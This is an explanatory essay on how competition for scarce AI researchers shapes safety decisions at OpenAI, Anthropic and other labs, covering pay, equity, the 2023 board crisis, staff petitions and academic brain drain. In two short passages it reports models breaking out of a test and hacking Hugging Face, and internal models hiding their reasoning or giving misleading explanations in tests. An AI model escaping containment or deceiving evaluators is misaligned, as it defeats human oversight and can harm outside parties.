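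Without competition for staff, OpenAI might not have given its employees shares. Investors could have paid for the chips while researchers kept their salaries and their stakes in other companies, as Altman had first planned. OpenAI said in 2019 that the new structure would let it "attract employees with startup-like equity", which is hard to explain except by competition for staff. When OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares in 2025, it again gave attracting and retaining talent as a reason in *Our structure*, alongside raising capital.

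Whether the 2019 change made AI more dangerous is disputed. OpenAI had built in several protections:

- The nonprofit's board stayed in control, and only a minority of its members could own a stake.
- Only board members without a stake could vote when the interests of investors or staff might conflict with the mission.
- Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost money.

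Karpathy warned Musk in January 2018, after moving to Tesla, that building a product would take attention away from research and that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether AI development needed enormous amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said the company's mission didn't necessarily.

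Staying a nonprofit had risks too, because a poorly funded OpenAI might have been careful but had no influence while Google built powerful AI first. OpenAI's change to a capped-profit company is therefore weak evidence that competition for staff increases risk. It is better evidence that the competition led OpenAI to drop a pay plan designed to keep researchers' judgment separate from their wealth. Four years later, the shares that staff received instead gave nearly everyone at OpenAI a financial interest in who ran it.

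### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him five days later. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to fire him, testified that no single act had led to the decision. She described a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

In between, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else at OpenAI who wanted to leave. By November 18 its lawyers were drawing up papers for a company to employ them. In *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, Luciano-Adams (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, didn't want the employees "to get picked off by these recruiters". He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting another AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according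 to Courthouse News.

According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft expected to spend nearly $25 billion to bring over Altman and his team. OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees then, so this would have been more than $30 million per employee. Much of it would presumably have replaced the shares they would have given up by leaving.

About 95% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and then stepped down. They accused the directors of incompetence and of never giving written evidence for their allegations against Altman. Many also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was about to hold a tender offer for employees' shares.

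For example, an engineer might have $3 million of shares and think they have a 90% chance of keeping their value if Altman returns, but only a 20% chance if he doesn't. Their expected value is then $2.7 million with him and $600,000 without him. Threatening to resign would normally be risky, but Microsoft has promised her a job. She therefore gains by signing the letter if it makes his return even slightly more likely, whatever she thinks of him.

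Employees may have had reasons other than money for signing the letter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes Toner as saying that some employees were about to make a lot of money, but that others loved their team, cared about their work or feared retaliation from Altman. The article treats the letter as only modest evidence that the board was wrong, because people could have signed it for many different reasons.

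There is good evidence that the job offers influenced the board. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it made the threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, told the court that he changed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called the reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra.

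It is harder to say whether the reversal increased risk. Sutskever had accused Altman, in a report to the other directors, of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". If he was right, bringing Altman back made OpenAI less safe than keeping him out would have. All the directors who had opposed Altman, except Adam D'Angelo, also lost their seats. Nadella vetoed some possible replacements and approved others. He said he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

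OpenAI's new board, however, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published only a summary of its findings. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's complaint about oversight doesn't really contradict this, since a director can lose trust in a chief executive without objecting to any particular product. But WilmerHale's conclusion means the firing wasn't simply a decision to slow down that the staff then overturned.

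By the time the directors gave in, they also couldn't keep Altman out without losing the company. If they had refused to take him back, nearly all the staff might have moved to Microsoft, which had a duty to its shareholders and no nonprofit board above it. Reinstating him may have been safer than that. If risk did increase, it was because the board had to choose between these two outcomes.

Capital could explain much of that position. Microsoft was protecting a $13 billion investment and already supplied the computers OpenAI's researchers used. A company with plenty of cash but no chips could have offered the same salaries and tempted far fewer people. The board had also done a lot to lose the staff's support. WilmerHale found that it had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders or conducting a full inquiry. If the board had explained its decision better, it might have kept enough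 employees to survive.

This is the best evidence that a rival's job offers can change a major decision at an AI company, because a director who made the decision said so under oath. It is only moderate evidence that such offers increase risk. Nobody shortened a test or hurried a release to keep staff, and there was no bidding war in the usual sense, since Microsoft made its offer to everyone at once. Employees could also use the threat of leaving to demand more caution, as some staff campaigns tried to do in 2026.

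### Building frontier models to attract safety researchers

A company might also build more powerful models than it otherwise would because the best safety researchers want to study them. Supporters of Anthropic sometimes defend its work on frontier models this way. They argue that if a careful company stayed a year behind, its researchers would go to less careful competitors, and it would have little influence over how others built AI.

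Suppose a careful lab can hire 200 safety researchers if it has a frontier model but only 80 if it stays a year behind. The extra 120 would probably have done safety work somewhere else, so the gain is only the additional work they get done at the careful lab. If they get 50% more done there, the gain is equal to 60 extra researchers. But the new model may also lead rivals to speed up, and nobody knows how to weigh that against the gain.

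The argument that a lab needs the best model to recruit careful people also gives every lab a reason to speed up. If three labs believe it, two are always behind and think they have to catch up. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way when they wanted an impressive result in 2016 to attract talent, and DeepMind could have used the same reasoning about competing with OpenAI.

It is unclear how true the premise is. Researchers say they care about access to computing power, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for a new company that had no model, so a lab with a strong enough team and mission can attract safety researchers before it has a model to study. The founders presumably expected to have a large model soon, though, and a lab that promised never to build one might have had more trouble recruiting them.

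In its statements, Anthropic has mainly defended frontier work by arguing that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. This reason is separate from recruitment, since it would apply even if the company were in no danger of losing researchers. Its 2026 stock-market filing adds a commercial reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who blogs as thezvi, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, though it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company.

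Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. Because it was preparing to sell shares, Anthropic had an obvious reason to do so. It also had a reason to write more about competitors than about researchers' preferences, so recruitment may matter more to its decisions than the filing suggests.

If closing the loop is dangerous, as many critics believe, Anthropic has announced a risky choice, but the reason it gave was competition for business rather than for researchers. That supports Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk that companies may put the money to be made by being first ahead of safety. The case that Anthropic moved to the frontier because it needed to recruit safety researchers is weak, since the argument is plausible but no record of a decision supports it.

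### Experimental evidence on racing

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI risks, treats competition between developers as one reason they may do too little to reduce risk. It doesn't separate competition for staff from competition for customers or money, and real companies face all three at once. In an experiment, researchers can at least control what people compete for.

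*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment with 338 people, run in July 2026 or earlier. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split the points.

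Players also earned points in each round:

| Choices in a round | Points |
|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 1 each |
| One chooses Unsafe, the other Safe | 2.4 for Unsafe, 0.6 for Safe |
| Both choose Unsafe | 2 each |

A player who won or tied could still lose everything in a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

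In a nine-round race in the 60% group, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one chooses Unsafe once, in the first round, she finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points unless she has a setback. Her chance of a setback is one-ninth of 60%, or 6.7%, so she averages 103 points. Her rival gets 8.6. The rival can catch up only by choosing Unsafe too, and if both keep doing this, both take a lot of risk.

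Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied each other. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

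The finding in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. At that rate, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind. The *p*-value was 0.048, so a pattern at least this strong would occur by chance almost one time in 20 if position made no difference. When Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first choice in the race, the effect shrank to 21% and the *p*-value rose to 0.113, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

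The pattern also seems to have reversed for some players. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices. Because Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these tests in advance, they were more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance. A new experiment designed to test the effect of falling behind would be much more convincing.

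Even if the finding holds, hiring from rivals could make a race more or less dangerous. A follower that hires from the leader closes part of the gap. Based on the experiment, the follower should then become more careful and the leader less careful. Which effect is larger might depend on how close the two companies were before the hire.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because every player had one rival and the same prize to win, so it didn't test what people would do with less competition. Players also couldn't hire each other's staff. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident at a real AI company could harm millions of people who had no part in the race.

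## Does scarcity give researchers the power to demand more safety?

Each player in that experiment controlled a whole company, but a real chief executive has to persuade researchers to do the work. Researchers who are hard to replace can set conditions. They can ask for more testing instead of more pay, refuse to work on a project, or leave.

### What a researcher can bargain for

Suppose a lab values a researcher's work at $20 million a year, and a rival would pay her $12 million. She and the lab are both better off if she stays for any pay between those figures, and they settle on $16 million. She then offers to take $13 million if the lab spends an extra month testing its next model. If that month would cost the lab $80 million, the lab refuses, because her offer saves it only $3 million. If 30 researchers make the same offer, the lab saves $90 million and should accept.

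The 30 could also threaten to leave. Each departure would cost the lab $4 million a year (work worth $20 million, less pay of $16 million), so losing all 30 would cost $120 million, more than the delay would. But each of them would also give up $4 million by moving to the rival, and the lab may not believe that they care that much about testing. The threat is easier to believe if the rival is more careful, since they would then get safer practices in return for the lower pay. The 30 also have to stay united, even though a 31st researcher who says nothing still gets the safer model and keeps her full $16 million.

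Caution can also save a lab money, even before anyone complains. Economists since Adam Smith have argued that employers must pay more for work that people dislike, and they call the extra pay a *compensating pay difference*. If researchers dislike working for reckless labs, careful labs can hire them for less. How much less depends on how strongly the last people the reckless labs have to hire dislike working there, not on what researchers think on average.

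A minority of researchers who worry about safety affects what reckless labs pay only when researchers are scarce. Suppose 800 of 2,000 researchers want an extra $1 million a year to work at a reckless lab. If reckless labs need 1,000 people, they can hire them all from the 1,200 who don't mind and pay nothing extra. If they need 1,500, they have to attract 300 of the worried researchers. If they also can't tell who is worried, they have to pay all 1,500 the extra $1 million, and becoming careful would save them $1.5 billion a year.

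Some people in the industry think scarcity already gives researchers this power. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, left for Anthropic in 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that he would do basically the same job there. But neither the remark nor the move shows that careful labs pay researchers less. Showing that would require comparing the offers the same researcher got from labs with different reputations, and nobody has published such a comparison. Anthropic's shares have also risen so much that joining it early was a good financial decision whatever the motive.

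Researchers who dislike what their lab is doing can leave, or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers listen more to complaints from people who could go elsewhere, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most leave first. In Hirschman's example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve a state school are the first to move their children to a private one. Researchers should therefore have the most influence when they could leave easily but would rather stay.

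### The July 2026 petition

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier labs published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to control them, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later reported 1,324.

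Even if all the petition's signatories had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have been only about one in seven of those companies' employees. But they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. If only a few hundred to a few thousand people can build a frontier model, a large share of them may have signed.

The signatories asked nothing of their own employers and didn't say they would refuse work or resign. The companies found the petition easy to support, and none of their statements committed them to slow down. Anthropic posted that its own research pointed to the need for such tools (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). OpenAI said that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace, and that it wanted to join an effort led by the US government.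 Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that preaching doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger, although his chief scientist had signed (Huxiu, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车*, 2026).

It is hard to see the petition as staff forcing their employers to act. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei signed it and that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A week before the petition, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave executives their own reasons for alarm.

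The petition may have mattered more for what the signatories learned about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, wrote that he had signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. The 30 researchers in the example also need common knowledge, because none of them will risk a threat without knowing that the others are worried too.

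### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, one of the field's scarcest skills. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

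Coxon urged researchers at all the labs to "call for different conditions". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he thought slowing the race might require formal agreements between rivals or a temporary industry-wide ban on some kinds of capability work. Anthropic could not have granted either by itself.

Several colleagues who kept their jobs endorsed his concerns, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as people intend). Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Few companies would let a senior employee say this about their main product ten weeks before a stock-market listing. Anthropic presumably let Hubinger say it partly because he would be hard to replace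 and partly because its own executives say similar things.

Anthropic didn't immediately comment on the resignation. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but it made no public change that it attributed to Coxon. His influence came from the audience he reached rather than from the loss of his work. One departure from a company of more than 5,000 people, even in pretraining, puts little pressure on it, like the single researcher in the example who offers $3 million towards a delay costing $80 million.

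Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

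### OpenAI's lobbying and Brockman's donation

OpenAI's staff got more of what they wanted when they objected to the company's politics. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees told its global affairs team that they were disappointed. They also disliked OpenAI's links to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes strict AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given the super PAC $25 million.

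Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees at a tense meeting in May pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group. On June 1, OpenAI said in a post that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for staff, according to Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. OpenAI also stopped supporting the liability bill and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. Later, at the last moment, it backed a California bill on independent audits of AI companies.

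Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about this shift. OpenAI said that it had a lot of internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology, and how fast that technology is advancing, "ultimately drives" its policy positions. People close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation: voters had turned against AI, some regulation looked inevitable, and companies wanted to influence the rules while they could.

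Leading the Future's behaviour fits the third explanation. It endorsed New York's AI safety law after spending millions of dollars against the politician who sponsored it, and an affiliated group endorsed SB 315 after it passed. Neither group has AI researchers to keep happy. But they may just have been following OpenAI. The head of the affiliate told Transformer that OpenAI was one of its funders and that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future denies ever receiving money from OpenAI.

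The evidence that staff changed Brockman's mind is better. He and his wife had pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future, and in September he told colleagues that they had no plans to give more. He wrote that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*, which quotes a message obtained by the New York Times. Brockman wrote the message for staff, not the press, and gave the group's effect on them as a reason. He also complained that the group's actions kept reflecting on OpenAI, which could refer to its public reputation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned against the group, claimed some of the credit.

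Dropping the donation cost OpenAI nothing and didn't change its models. It also didn't stop Leading the Future, which was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and had received twice as much from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders as from the Brockmans.

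### Warnings about unreleased models

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that the two companies were struggling to control their most powerful internal systems. Some of these systems had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations in tests. Employees feared that executives were out of touch with the danger and would choose profit over safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*.

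They disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Neither company stopped. OpenAI said that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model. That delay is the closest either company came in these months to the extra month of testing in the example, because it held up the work that makes models more powerful. But Anthropic said the delay was to strengthen security, and it isn't known whether any researcher had asked for it or threatened to leave without it.

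Executives may also have slowed down because they agreed with their staff. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By then OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Separating staff pressure from executives' own fears would require a case in which executives wanted to go ahead but gave way to their staff. Brockman's donation may be such a case, but there is no equally clear one involving a decision about a model.

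Mills' sources also spoke anonymously, less than two months after OpenAI had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. People who warn the public anonymously can't easily bargain with their employer.

### What shares do to independence

Pay in shares affects both researchers' willingness to resign over safety and their willingness to campaign for it inside the company. Take the engineer from the earlier example, who has $33 million of vested Anthropic stock and another $33 million still to vest. If a pause in training lowered the share price by 10%, she would lose $6.6 million on paper. If she resigned, she would lose the whole $33 million that hasn't vested. Campaigning for a pause would therefore cost her much less than leaving, even if the campaign succeeded. But Anthropic's managers can work this out too, so they have less reason to fear that she will leave.

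She also has a reason not to want the pause. On the morning Mills' report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time, in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The report may not have caused the fall, but staff who think it did have learned that speaking up could cost them money.

Selling shares weakens these ties. A researcher who has sold a tenth of her vested stock for $3.3 million can live for years without a salary, and a further fall in the share price no longer threatens her home or her children's education. Competition for staff has also weakened the ties a little. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that top researchers have won, and the sooner their stock vests, the sooner they can leave without losing it.

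Employees can also use their wealth to push for safety through politics. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Few employees elsewhere could afford the average gift of about $31,000, but the Brockmans had given the other side over 100 times the seven employees' total.

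Coxon has pledged to donate his Anthropic equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted on the day the company listed. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs. Donors don't get richer when the price of their pledged shares rises, but they still have a reason to want it to rise, because their chosen charities get more. Someone who believes the money will save many lives might even find it harder to accept a costly pause.

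No one knows yet whether wealth will lead many people to leave Anthropic. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on November 19, the day of the listing, and no data on departures since then is public. Two weeks is too short to tell. Staff still can't sell most of their shares, so a wave of departures would more likely come next year. Some of those people would be retiring or starting companies, so the number who leave won't by itself show how many are worried about safety.

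### Who leaves and who joins

Protest resignations can make a lab less cautious. Suppose a lab needs 65 people to train a model, and 40 people on its team of 100 would refuse to help because they thought the model unsafe. That would leave only 60, too few to train it. But if 15 of the 40 resign in protest first, and only 3 of their 15 replacements would refuse, the number who would refuse falls to 28, and the lab has enough people to train the model.

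OpenAI may have moved in this direction. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and its former mission alignment chief. They may have left for other reasons, and their successors may be just as careful. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February one researcher left OpenAI citing ethical concerns and another left Anthropic, in part to write poetry. A resignation can still help if the researcher joins a more careful lab or persuades the public. Coxon, for example, reached far more people by leaving than he could have from inside.

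Newcomers can change a lab's views even more than departures do. Anthropic has grown so fast that more than four-fifths of its staff joined in less than two years, while its shares were rising sharply in value. Amodei has reportedly worried that people are coming for the money rather than the mission.

A careful lab that pays less than its rivals partly avoids this problem. Suppose rivals pay $3 million a year, and one applicant would give up to $1.5 million of that to work somewhere careful, while another would give up nothing. If the careful lab offers $2 million, only the first accepts. If a rising share price makes the same job worth $5 million, both want it, and the lab needs another way to tell them apart.

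Anthropic asks job candidates in interviews how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal, which relays reports by Fortune and Axios. An anonymous poster on Blind, a forum for tech workers, described the process and said they would not be happy with that outcome. The question probably screens out few people, because anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer. It may still be useful to Anthropic, since staff who were asked it would find it easier to object if the company later put its share price first.

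### When leverage favours caution

Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman. Nearly all the staff shared one simple demand, that Altman return, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Researchers who want more caution don't yet have either advantage.

The researchers agree that there is a danger, but not on what their employers should do about it. Even the petition's signatories differ, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools for pacing AI should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Researchers might get further with a narrower demand, such as no new training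 run until outside evaluators have tested the last model. The campaign against Brockman's donation was similarly narrow, since it concerned a single decision and everyone could see whether he had changed it.

Researchers who want more safety also need a more careful lab to go to. OpenAI's researchers had Anthropic as an option, and Leike and Coxon both went there. Anthropic's researchers have no obviously more careful frontier lab to join, and a new one would need billions of dollars' worth of chips before it could offer them similar work. Those who have sold enough shares can stop working, and then they no longer help any lab race, as they would if they joined a rival, but few people want to stop at the peak of their careers.

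Researchers have the power to demand more safety only while the lab needs them. If AI models could choose and run experiments as well as people do, a lab could lose 30 researchers and barely slow down. Researchers who expect that within two years have good reason to make their demands now, but a company with the same expectation can agree to discuss the demands and wait until it no longer needs them.

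## What happens to safety research when AI companies outbid everyone else?

Frontier labs also hire safety researchers, often from universities, nonprofits and governments that can't match their pay. The effect on safety depends on what those researchers work on next. Suppose a university researcher who studies how to catch models lying takes a job at a lab. If the lab has her make its models faster instead, there is one fewer safety researcher. If she keeps studying lying, the amount of safety research stays about the same, but her employer now decides which models she tests and what she can publish.

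### Moves from safety work to capability work

Nobody has measured how many people switch from safety work to capability work. The main labs don't publish counts of their safety staff that outsiders could compare over time, so the evidence is mostly a few well-known cases. Lilian Weng, who led safety research at OpenAI before she left, is reportedly going back to work on using AI to improve AI. Other researchers moved from one safety team to another, which leaves the total number of safety researchers unchanged. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, went from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*.

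Many safety researchers could easily switch to capability work because the skills overlap. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, describes a role for people who can debug unfamiliar systems and fix performance bottlenecks. An older METR advertisement listed experience at a frontier lab and skill at making training runs more efficient as advantages. Labs pay for the same skills in capability work, so when that pay rises, employers have to pay more for safety researchers too.

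Higher pay may do less to draw researchers from safety to capability work within a single lab. If both groups are on the same pay scale, a researcher wouldn't earn more by switching, but labs don't publish how they set share grants for each group. The two groups can also be hard to tell apart. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents and also improves the product.

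The labs' money and prestige can also bring new people into safety work. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his field's most prestigious award in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. His move took a star professor from mathematics without taking anyone from existing safety research.

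### The drain from universities

The evidence on moves from universities to companies is much better, though it covers AI research in general rather than safety. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked published papers to US Census records of jobs and earnings, and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share of them working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

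The pay needed to be in the top 1% of earners in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million over the two decades, in 2015 dollars, while in academia it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million. The best-paid researchers earned considerably more, because these figures are the minimum for the top 1% and exclude unexercised stock options.

Most researchers faced a smaller gap. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 in industry and $77,000 in academia. These averages overstate what a professor would gain by leaving, because the academic figures include doctoral students and part-time teachers. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry with similar people who moved between universities, and found that the leavers' earnings rose by 63% more.

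The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. If nobody came back, a university department would lose 20% of its researchers over ten years at the lower rate and 29% at the higher one. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

Researchers who went to industry also wrote 65% fewer papers a year than those who changed universities, and obtained 530% more patents, although from a low base. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar drop in publishing using data on 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after moving to one of six large technology companies, researchers were publishing 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce the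 number of public AI papers by about 1,050 a year. They are cautious about this estimate because some researchers may publish unusually fast before they move in order to get hired, which would exaggerate the later drop. The movers also produced more highly cited AI papers, so the loss in quality may be smaller than the loss in quantity.

Publishing seems to help companies find the people they want. ICLR, a leading AI conference, releases referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues used these scores to compare authors whose papers got similar scores but different decisions. An acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two, with the largest effect among students and postdocs. A university that trains someone to do publishable research therefore also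 makes that person more visible to the companies it competes with for researchers.

Both studies miss the most recent bidding. The Census data stop in 2021, and the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. For 2026 there are only anecdotes. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, relays a report by The Information that names four professors who left for Meta, Anthropic or Google DeepMind by July, one of them on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply and that he expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's computing power and return to working with graduate students who have hardly any equipment. If he is right, universities would keep losing people even if they matched the labs' salaries.

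Losing young professors probably does the most damage. Schneier, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the next year as researchers with average citations who were ten years in. If a lab hires a professor who would have trained one safety researcher a year for 20 years, the lab gains one person and the field could eventually lose 20. The real loss would be smaller because some of those students would find another supervisor and some would have joined labs anyway.

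Universities are still recruiting for work that doesn't need many chips. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reports fast-growing demand for philosophers who specialise in AI, in an otherwise terrible job market for the humanities. These hires may help with questions about what AI systems should value, but they won't replace researchers who can look for hidden faults in large models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes this technical work as moving to AI companies and to nonprofits that have more money than universities and can act faster.

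### METR's vacancies

Nonprofits have trouble hiring too. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, which had about 35 staff in the summer of 2026. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough people, and that ideally it would be many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited how many questions they could study, especially about how models reason internally. METR was offering $286,000 to $503,000 a year for the evaluation job. It later secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

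An economist might object that an employer who can't fill a job at $503,000 should offer more. METR seems to have more than enough money to raise pay, since $71 million would pay all 35 staff the midpoint of its salary range, $394,500, for about five years, ignoring other costs.

But METR would need a very large raise to match the labs' pay. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, and its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its pay was close to theirs except that it offered no equity. OpenAI's stock pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, three times METR's highest advertised salary. If METR added $1.5 million a year to everyone's pay, the $71 million would last about 13 months. At the salaries METR can sustain, Barnes is right that people are the limit rather than money, but a much richer METR could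 probably hire more of the people who now go to labs.

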